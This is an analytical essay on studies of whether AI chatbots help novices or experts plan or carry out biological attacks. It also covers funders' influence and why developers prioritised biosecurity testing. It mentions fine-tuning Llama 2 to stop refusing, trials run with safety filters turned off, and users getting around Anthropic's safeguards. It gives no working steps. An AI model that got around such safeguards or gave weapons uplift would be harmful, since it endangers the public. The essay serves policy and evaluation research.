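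The only experiment was a classroom exercise at MIT. Kevin Esvelt, co-founder of SecureBio, and colleagues asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four pathogens and outlined how people might obtain or make them. No group tried to learn the same things from the internet alone, so the exercise couldn't show that the chatbots made any difference.

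Policy writers cited it anyway. The Center for AI Safety used it to support a claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for creating some of the deadliest known pathogens. The policy paper cited it twice, and some of the policy paper's own sources cited it too. An official who read a few of these documents could easily have thought they drew on several experiments.

Open Philanthropy had funded most of the groups involved. By 1a3orn's count, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

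1a3orn then examined a newer SecureBio study on whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic pathogens. Participants with some training in biology openly asked two versions of Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, for help in obtaining a known pandemic virus. One was the standard version, and the other was a version the researchers had trained to stop refusing and had fed virology papers. The participants found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had found every step in published sources, but they did not test how far the participants would have got without a model.

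One policy paper and one extra study are a small sample. 1a3orn chose the policy paper because AI policy experts had praised it, but a commenter pointed out that those experts were its co-authors. The paper may not have been typical, though its footnotes were still weak.

### What the researchers conceded

One of the SecureBio study's authors replied under the essay that the team had discussed adding an internet-only group but decided against it, and agreed that this had been a loss. The author also agreed that the study did not show that the downloadable models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. One of the policy paper's authors accepted that 1a3orn had made valid criticisms of the paper's biology sources and the strength of its claims.

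Both groups said their main concern was future models. The policy paper stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. The SecureBio author argued that better models would act as cheap tutors, and challenged sceptics to bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug development or general biology research over the next three to ten years. The author suggested that anyone unwilling to take that bet should explain why weapons research would be different.

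This is a reasonable argument, but the experiment adds little to it. The participants found only some of the steps, and the researchers said that the danger was coming. If the participants had found every step, the researchers could have said that it had arrived. Since either result would have supported the same conclusion, the experiment isn't evidence for it. 1a3orn also complained that the policy paper's factual claims were about models indefinitely far in the future, while its recommendations were about the near future.

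In another defence, a SecureBio employee said that people in the field had partly based their views on examples they considered too dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that someone could misunderstand a secret example, and that secrecy makes such mistakes hard to correct. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that uses secret evidence to argue for new laws needs to be "absolutely above reproach", and should pay trusted critics to examine that evidence. Such a review would answer much of the complaint about secrecy.

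### The first controlled trials

RAND and OpenAI both published comparisons with an internet-only group in January 2024.

RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts judged how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The models were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the trial may have underestimated what a model without safeguards could do.

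Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon worked on the experiment, had given senators a more alarming preview the month before. He said that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side, and he called the finding preliminary because so few teams took part. The two accounts probably differ because they report different measures. RAND's main result was for the viability of the whole plan, and an improvement in the operational half may not show up when experts judge it together with a scientific half that is no better. Chance may also have contributed. Researchers who test two independent measures at the usual 5% level have almost a 10% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists.

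Open Philanthropy had by then given RAND a large grant for biosecurity. RAND still published a result that gave little support to the fears its donor was funding people to work on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funding predetermined its findings.

OpenAI ran a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy with GPT-4, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of the accuracy gains was statistically significant, so OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-4 made no difference. Still, the experts seemed to gain more than the students, while most of the public worry was about amateurs.

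In 2025, Esvelt ran a smaller comparison, asking trained biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat. Those with AI models did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models made up information, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Esvelt was also behind the MIT exercise, which had no control group. This study had one, and Esvelt published its result even though it didn't support the claim that AI models add to the danger.

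### The argument over tacit knowledge

By the end of 2024 the published evidence favoured the sceptics. Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on language models and specialised biological design tools in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which appeared at a computing ethics conference the following year. They found much of the research speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that current systems did not appear to pose an immediate risk. They wanted better experiments before anyone drew firm conclusions about future models. Some of them worked at Cohere, which develops language models, so critics of philanthropic funding have reason to be wary of that commercial interest too.

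Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on the "dominant narrative" about bioterrorism, took a position between the two camps. In 2024, Lentzos and colleagues complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both apathy and hyperbole were obscuring the real risks.

In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked whether developers' tests measure the risk of someone making a biological weapon. They pointed out that the tests mostly cover knowledge and short tasks on a computer, but making a weapon also requires manual skill and getting a long sequence of steps to work.

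Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued almost the reverse in a RAND paper that same month. They thought developers and critics had both exaggerated the importance of tacit knowledge, because people can put much of what seems unwritten into words. They cited a Norwegian terrorist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training in chemistry. They also reported that three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus.

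The explosives example shows that a determined amateur can learn dangerous skills alone, but pathogens, unlike explosives, have to be kept alive. The demonstration with the three models is more relevant, though experts judged the written advice and no novice tried to follow it. Both sides made claims about what beginners could do in a laboratory when hardly anyone had watched them try.

### Novices in the laboratory

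Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot study in 2025 with ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The group with an AI model seemed to do somewhat better at a routine task with harmless bacteria, but ten people were far too few to be sure.

The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, half of whom were studying biology or a related subject. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials.

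The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and limited the other 76 to the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' safety filters turned off. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. Before assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out for themselves what equipment and materials they needed.

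Four of the participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The other results were a little more favourable to the models. In one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference just missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

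This is decent evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says only that the result gives the team "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

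The result still surprised the people who had expected most from the models. A group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without them. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results. The author cautions that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

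Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the sceptics' view that some skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. But the trial also gave the other side some support, because more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, and experts often treat this as a skill that needs one.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The low success rate might mean that the advice was bad, or that novices lacked the skill to carry out good advice. Better models would fix the first problem but might do much less about the second.

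Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two. With others at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original study had recorded 56 people in the model group as asking for the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made it look as though most had failed at the lab work.

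The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested the right pieces of DNA along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Choosing the pieces was done on a computer, and the models had often given incorrect advice about it.

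Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible. But most of the 29 people who got this far still failed, even with a perfect choice of materials. Those 29 were also probably more careful or more able than the rest, so 41% may be too high an estimate for novices in general.

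The transcripts also show that errors were still a serious obstacle in mid-2025, although Casagrande had forecast in 2023 that they would stop being one within about a year.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) give SecureBio's broader answer to the sceptics in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to measure liquids or keep samples sterile within days under supervision, or within weeks alone. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, and point to the 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, who enter an international synthetic biology competition each year.

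The distinction is useful, and it explains why participants in the Active Site trial could do well at one task and badly at the whole sequence. The competition is weaker evidence, since student teams usually have mentors and work together. Jia and colleagues have not shown publicly that the easier skills would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and doing so would probably mean publishing information they don't want to spread. After eight weeks of half-day sessions in a good laboratory, only 9 of the 153 novices, with or without AI, had completed the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, which Active Site did for the participants.

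### Larger gains on paper

The results look very different when people only need to answer questions. In a trial that included SecureBio's virology test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Participants spent up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks, and 89.6% reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

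The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that this was roughly a rise from 5% to 17%, so the novices with models still got most of the work wrong. There were also few participants. Ten did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and another 47 did the programming ones. The trial therefore covered many questions but provides much less evidence about how the benefit varies from person to person.

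The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, so the user was holding the model back. This is the reverse of the usual worry that tests exaggerate what a user can do. The result suggests that novices could gain more as they learn when to trust a model, or as companies build products that need less skill to use.

As a test, writing an attack plan falls somewhere between answering a quiz and doing laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 people with little specialist training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 139 of them worked on biology. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

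Amazon's model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon added protections before releasing it more widely. Of the four fields, the model gave the least uplift in biology, which gets most of the testing.

However, Amazon set a demanding standard. It counted a gain only if the gain was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. The scenarios also called for at least 100 casualties, whereas the biosecurity funders mostly worry about pandemics that could kill millions.

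Experts may gain more from AI models than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that people with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic's own trials fit that suggestion. In one with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. The graders considered none of their plans fully workable.

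Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts. METR's author thinks such trials are essential but will be much harder to run. There are fewer experts to recruit, success in new research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and the work could be dangerous.

### Do the results follow the money?

1a3orn's most serious charge was that Open Philanthropy paid for research that would always find a danger. The table sorts the main controlled trials by funder.

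| Trial | Who paid | Task | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Unclear; RAND was an Open Philanthropy grantee | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | Written answers | Small gains in accuracy, not significant |
| Esvelt, 2025 | Unclear | Predicting the effects of a new threat | Slightly worse with AI, not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Unclear | Laboratory work | Possible gain, not significant |
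| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Experts' plans | Significant gain |
| Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Laboratory work | No significant difference in the main result |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unclear; authors mostly at Scale AI and SecureBio | Computer tasks | Large gain |
| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon | Attack plans | No material gain |

Eight trials are too few for a proper statistical test, and the funding of half of them is unclear. Still, the results seem to depend more on the task than on the funder. The largest gain came from questions that people could answer on a computer, and trials of physical work found modest gains or none. The most reassuring laboratory result came from the Active Site trial, which had philanthropic funding from Sentinel Bio as well as money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

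Both of those funders had a representative on the advisory board that approved the trial's publication. They could advise on the design but had no authority over it. The board also included Kathleen Vogel, a scholar known for arguing that the need for tacit knowledge slows weapons programmes. The trial came close to what 1a3orn had asked for, which was research that invited informed critics in and could have come out either way.

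RAND's later work supports the same conclusion. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and other donors. The researchers tested whether seven AI models could choose and operate specialised biology software. Many scored around 80% on plain questions about which tool to use, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not operate the tools consistently. The researchers called for more testing, as is common in research papers, but they reported these failures openly.

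The table can include only trials with published results. Meta has mentioned a trial of its Llama 4 model with novices but hasn't given the numbers. If companies or charities tend not to publish results they dislike, the published record could overstate or understate the danger.

### Early claims and later evidence

The early claims went further than the evidence supported. Jeff Alstott of RAND warned senators that existing models could already help people cause pandemics. About four months later, a RAND trial found that models from that summer had not significantly improved anyone's plans. Policy writers also cited an exercise as evidence for claims it could not have supported. Some researchers were more careful. One, whose essay is in 1a3orn's chain of citations, asked for the experiments that were missing.

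Later evidence supports some of the early claims better than others. The prediction that models would soon know as much practical virology as specialists, and could pass some of that knowledge to amateurs, has held up well. Zhang and colleagues' results would have been hard to imagine with the models of 2023. Esvelt and others at SecureBio were right to insist that critics look ahead.

The claim that models would let a novice do dangerous laboratory work has much less support. Anthropic expected serious danger within two or three years of July 2023. At the two-year mark, the Active Site trial found no significant advantage in completing the core tasks. By July 2026, the three-year mark, companies had released much stronger models, but nobody seems to have published another laboratory trial of that size. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' advice had improved, which is a reason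 to expect a larger effect now but doesn't show how much larger.

METR's author wants trials like Active Site's at least twice a year. The first took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and the author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, a little over 1% of what Coefficient Giving has spent on biosecurity so far in 2026.

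## Would biology have come first without this network?

Developers made biology a priority before anyone had run a laboratory trial of how much AI models help a novice, so the results of such trials can't be the reason. Open Philanthropy and the experts it funded may have encouraged that choice. But governments already feared biological weapons, the leaders of AI companies had their own views and interests, and a contagious pathogen may be the worst thing a chatbot could help someone make.

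### What each explanation predicts

These explanations overlap but predict different things. Officials who feared biological weapons for their own reasons would want biology tests whichever party was in power, and would probably want nuclear and chemical tests too. Companies hoping to burden smaller rivals would lobby for expensive testing rules and drop safeguards that drove customers away. If biology is the worst danger, people who have little contact with each other should reach that view independently and shift their attention when another danger overtakes it. If biology came first because of the funders, developers closer to them should give it more attention than those further away.

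Governments feared biological weapons long before GiveWell first looked into biosecurity in 2013. The treaty banning these weapons dates from 1972, and by 2012 the United States was spending billions of dollars a year on civilian biodefence, partly because of the 2001 anthrax letters. Suppliers of synthetic DNA formed a consortium in 2009 to check orders for dangerous sequences, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first federal guidance to 2010. COVID-19 later showed every government how much harm a pandemic could do.

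This history helps explain why officials listened to warnings about AI and biology. It does less to explain why biology took priority over other weapons, which officials had feared for at least as long. The passage Anthropic quoted from developers' July 2023 commitments to the White House mentioned biosecurity and cybersecurity, but not nuclear or chemical weapons.

### The developers' own reasons

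Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, trained as a biophysicist and did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school before working on AI. Four days after the White House announced the commitments, he testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorts AI risks by how soon they would arrive. It lists bias, privacy and misinformation as existing problems. It says that within two or three years people might misuse AI's scientific skills to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology", and that later, highly autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* shows that he focused his short opening remarks on the second category, especially biology.

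Amodei wanted security risks to have top priority in testing because they were severe and near. He also thought the long-term risks were too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested working first on nearer ones that "serve as practice for them". Testing for biological risk is useful practice for a company that mainly fears losing control of AI, because the company has to decide what level of ability is too dangerous, measure it, and hold back a model that reaches it. That would be a reason to start with biology even if the danger from pathogens were modest, though testing for hacking would have given developers practice too.

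Amodei's testimony does not clearly show that these concerns arose separately from the network. He referred the senators to Jason Matheny's testimony from March, and Matheny became an Anthropic trustee two months after the hearing. Anthropic also influenced the government. Amodei said the company had briefed US officials and private research institutes on its biology results, and that all of them had found the results disquieting.

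Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) later gave two reasons for concentrating on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, while most other weapons have local effects. Cheaper made-to-order DNA, standard laboratory kits and widely available equipment have also removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect people, so knowledge matters more.

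Contagion is a good reason to rank biological weapons above chemical ones, and it is obvious without help from philanthropists. The argument about falling obstacles resembles one that Kevin Esvelt, SecureBio's co-founder, had been making for years. Anthropic could have reached that argument on its own, but the same article uses SecureBio's virology test to show how fast Claude had improved. The network seems to have influenced how Anthropic explained its decision, whether or not it influenced the decision itself.

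Anthropic also seems to have been inclined to see danger. In 2024 it ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some using Claude and some only the internet, and found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. That is a fair reading of the internet-only group's results, and Anthropic stressed that the study was tiny and the tasks basic. But a company less worried about biology might have paid more attention to the lack of evidence that Claude helped.

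### Does fear of biology pay?

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk up frightening risks to get rules that suit large firms. Amodei's testimony lends this suspicion some support. He suggested that the law should require every new model to pass safety tests before release, and he warned that criminals could repurpose powerful open-source models. An established developer with a biology contractor would find such rules much easier to meet than a start-up would. Meeting them would be even harder for a company that lets anyone download its models, because it can't monitor how people use the copies.

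Amodei also told the senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. A slowdown could benefit whichever company is ahead, but it is harder to see the commercial benefit of safeguards that annoy paying customers. Anthropic's biology restrictions did annoy customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got around its safeguards. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm.

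The bigger problem is that commercial interest doesn't explain why companies tested so heavily for biological risk, although it may help explain why some of them welcome regulation. Fear of hacking would justify the same licences and compulsory tests, and a developer can demonstrate hacking much more convincingly. Fear of blame may be a stronger commercial motive, since a company whose product helped start a pandemic would be unlikely to survive.

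### Five risks compared

The table compares biology with four other risks that developers have considered. The entries on experts, threat models and ease of testing are rough judgments.

| Risk | Who had money | Experts available to developers | Threat model in 2023 | Ease of testing | Testing that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Governments, Open Philanthropy and similar funders | Many, including Gryphon and SecureBio | Ready: a would-be attacker who lacks skill | Easy for knowledge, hard for laboratory work | The most tests and nearly all the human trials |
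| Cyber | Governments and a large security industry | Many, including developers' own staff | Ready: attacks happen every day | Easiest: the model can carry out the attack on an isolated system | Second in number of tests, now first in OpenAI's release decisions |
| Chemical | Mostly governments | Some, often at the same contractors as biology | Ready, but most harm stays local | Much like biology | Few separate tests |
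| Nuclear and radiological | Governments and foundations such as MacArthur | Many, but secrecy limits what they can share | Ready, with materials as the main obstacle | Hard for outsiders, because key facts are classified | Little published |
| Persuasion | Governments, foundations and social media companies | Many, mostly academics | Disputed: hard to say what would count as a catastrophe | Easy to run experiments, hard to interpret them | Some early tests, then a lower priority at OpenAI |

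The amount of funding for a risk is a poor predictor of how much AI models are tested for it. Nuclear weapons have attracted enormous public budgets and decades of philanthropy, but AI developers have published few tests of their models for nuclear risk. Having a threat model ready doesn't explain the differences in testing well either, since every risk except persuasion had one.

If AI companies had prioritized risks by ease of testing, cyber would have led from the start and persuasion would have ranked much higher. Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people's opinions before and after they talk to a model, and Gryphon was already building software to answer vaccine misinformation when Anthropic hired it to work on pathogens. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main risks in its first safety framework, from December 2023, but dropped it from the April 2025 version.

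Chemical risk can also be tested on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an experiment with an AI drug-discovery system that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, the system produced tens of thousands of candidates within hours, including known poisons. OpenAI nonetheless puts biology ahead of chemistry because the potential harm is more severe.

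The amount of testing each risk gets best matches a combination of how bad the worst case is and how easily developers can test for it. Biology ranks high on both. A nuclear attack could be as bad, but companies can't easily test for that risk without classified information. Chemical knowledge is easy to test, but the worst case is smaller. Hacking ability was always easy to test, but early models had so little of it that a catastrophe seemed remote.

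This explanation also fits the later shift in OpenAI's release decisions, where cyber overtook biology once models could break into well-defended systems. Philanthropic money can't easily explain that shift, because Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity was growing quickly over the same period.

Five cases can't prove much, and the availability of experts fits them almost as well as the size of the worst case does. Biology and cyber both had specialists who could work fairly freely with private companies, while many nuclear specialists can't discuss the details that matter most. The size of the worst case is also partly a matter of opinion, and developers often heard those opinions from people in the biosecurity network. Even without the network, people would know that a virus can spread around the world, but its work contributed a good deal to the belief that a novice with a chatbot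 might create one.

Text-based tests may also make biological risk look more urgent than it is. Developers' question sets measure the part of biology that models are best at, and high scores give developers a reason to commission more tests, even if they are weak evidence of whether anyone could do the lab work.

### A government with no fondness for effective altruism

The Trump administration is a useful test of how much the network mattered, because its officials have attacked effective altruism and scrapped the Biden order that RAND helped draft. The administration kept biology on the agenda but dropped persuasion. In May 2025 President Trump signed his own order on the safety and security of biological research. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July, with a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity". The same plan directed NIST, the government's standards agency,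 to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

Federal testing continued too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed agreements in May 2026 to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The announcement doesn't say how many of those evaluations covered each subject, but *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists biosecurity among the subjects of the new tests. The centre also evaluates rival countries' AI systems, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

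In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for certain dangerous experiments on pathogens. The policy also set up a group of officials from several agencies to watch developments in AI and biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules on synthetic DNA, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must check orders and customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the rules, but points out that privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone.

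These policies are good evidence that biosecurity has political support outside the network, but weaker evidence that the administration would have put biology first in AI testing, because neither puts its main duties on AI developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the July policy generally does not cover purely computational research, and the DNA rules apply to suppliers and their customers.

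Much of the administration's interest comes from COVID-19 and from its view that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory. But its staffing did not suggest that biosecurity was a high priority. The White House had as many as 30 people working on it at the end of the Biden administration, former officials told the Inquirer, and at times under Trump it had nobody on it full-time. The DNA rules came 15 months late. Officials became much keener on government oversight of AI in spring 2026, after new models proved able to hack computer networks. That summer, OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risk. The administration's interest in testing therefore revived because of concern about hacking, and biology received more attention afterwards.

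Funded experts also advised this government. A part-time employee from RAND was one of the few people advising the White House on biosecurity. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions briefing staff at the federal testing centre who were working on biology standards. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes the plan's DNA screening requirement as one of the centre's own main recommendations. The requirement also appeared in Trump's May order and, before that, in Biden's, so the centre may not have been the reason the plan included it. Still, the government had lost most of its own specialists, so it probably relied more on outside ones.

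### The June 2026 letter

In early June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, signed a letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. They asked for checks on orders and customers, and for records that would let investigators trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the full letter. NSCEB (2026), the congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week, and many more scientists signed later.

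The Berkman Klein Center's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) quotes one signatory, Ben Brooks, on the "unusual bedfellows" it brought together. The other signatories include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*; the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group that releases open models; executives of several companies that make DNA; and Nancy Connell, who had complained about the pursuit of Open Philanthropy grants at Johns Hopkins. Critics of the funders and of the AI companies can evidently agree that mandatory screening and recordkeeping are sensible.

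The organisers were closer to the funders. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* names them as the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, two Washington think tanks. The institute received $2.2 million in 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* (2021), and another $9.3 million over three years, according to its *Institute for Progress General Support* (2023). The later grants came under innovation policy, which includes subjects such as immigration, and not under biosecurity.

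Sentinel Bio's founders also signed the letter, as did the leaders of SecureBio, NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre. The letter's main evidence about AI is SecureBio's best-known result, that models now outperform virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialities. Sentinel Bio's founders published a strategy for DNA screening on the institute's website the same month, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Its goals for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

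The letter doesn't show that its signatories want AI companies to test for biology before anything else. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", so an AI sceptic could sign it, and they called the evidence about today's threat "genuinely mixed". Making the request also cost AI companies little, because DNA suppliers pay for the screening.

Many of those suppliers wanted the law anyway. Companies that screen carefully compete with others that save money by not doing so. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits the policy's momentum to bipartisan and industry support and recent biosecurity incidents, but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would prevent capture and notes that free screening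 tools should help small suppliers. AEI, a conservative think tank, drew on interviews with companies and scientists who already supported legislation, so its report may give too little weight to opponents' concerns. The commercial motive is easier to see among DNA suppliers than among AI developers.

### Agreement or copying?

By September 2025, Anthropic could point out that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the twelve companies they studied published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already produced the first examples. If the later companies mostly borrowed from those two, the twelve frameworks represent something closer to two independent judgments than twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI also had some of the closest ties to Open Philanthropy.

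Meta's behaviour fits both copying and independent concern. It ran twice as many biology tests as cyber tests on its small coding model, although such a model seems more likely to help a hacker than a bioterrorist. Meta therefore seems to have been following a standard checklist. But it also paid for two new biology tests of its own, which a company that only wanted to complete the checklist would be unlikely to do.

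Meta and xAI also have some ties to the network. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, founded Scale AI, which worked with SecureBio on the study of novices answering biology questions. When xAI launched in 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, as an adviser. These ties are looser than Anthropic's and don't show that the network led either company to test for biological risk.

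Chinese developers are further from this network, and the limited evidence suggests they do less about biology. OpenAI, which competes with them, said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models did not appear to have the same protections built in, the Inquirer reports. Missing protections don't prove that a company never tested its model. A gap like this is what one would expect if the network mattered, but Chinese companies are also further from the US government and its testing centre. A better test would be whether they neglect biology more than they neglect hacking and other risks.

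Copying explains how biology got onto so many lists better than it explains why biology stayed there. Companies revise these lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025, and a governance framework it published in May 2026 covers a related risk, harmful manipulation. The following month Anthropic proposed that governments make developers test for biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and the automation of research. Biology has stayed on the lists through these changes, even though testing for it is expensive and the safeguards irritate customers. Laws that refer to the frameworks help keep it there, but the companies that test most go well beyond what those laws require.

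### What the network probably changed

Without Open Philanthropy, developers would very probably still have tested for biological risk, since officials were already worried and Gryphon's expertise came mostly from government work. Cyber risk might have shared top priority with biology from the start, or overtaken it sooner.

The network may have led developers to adopt stronger safeguards sooner. Anthropic first switched on its tighter protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because rising test scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with basic scientific training make weapons. SecureBio had published its virology results the month before. With fewer difficult tests, developers would have had less reason to act then and might have waited for clearer evidence. But they might instead have assumed the models were dangerous and acted earlier, so the effect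 on timing is uncertain, and was probably months or a year or two.

The network's effect on the depth of testing is clearer. SecureBio wrote or helped write most of the prominent public tests, and Sentinel Bio helped pay for the largest laboratory trial. Contractors such as Deloitte and Signature Science could have done some of this work for developers. But contractors usually report to their clients, so without the network there would probably have been fewer tests that companies could share and outsiders could examine.

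The network has probably had the most influence on which kind of biology developers test. Public tests focus on viruses and novices, which closely matches the funders' worries, although Gryphon's rubric suggests that some of this focus would have arisen anyway. Without the network, tests would probably have covered a wider range of attackers, as well as smaller attacks.
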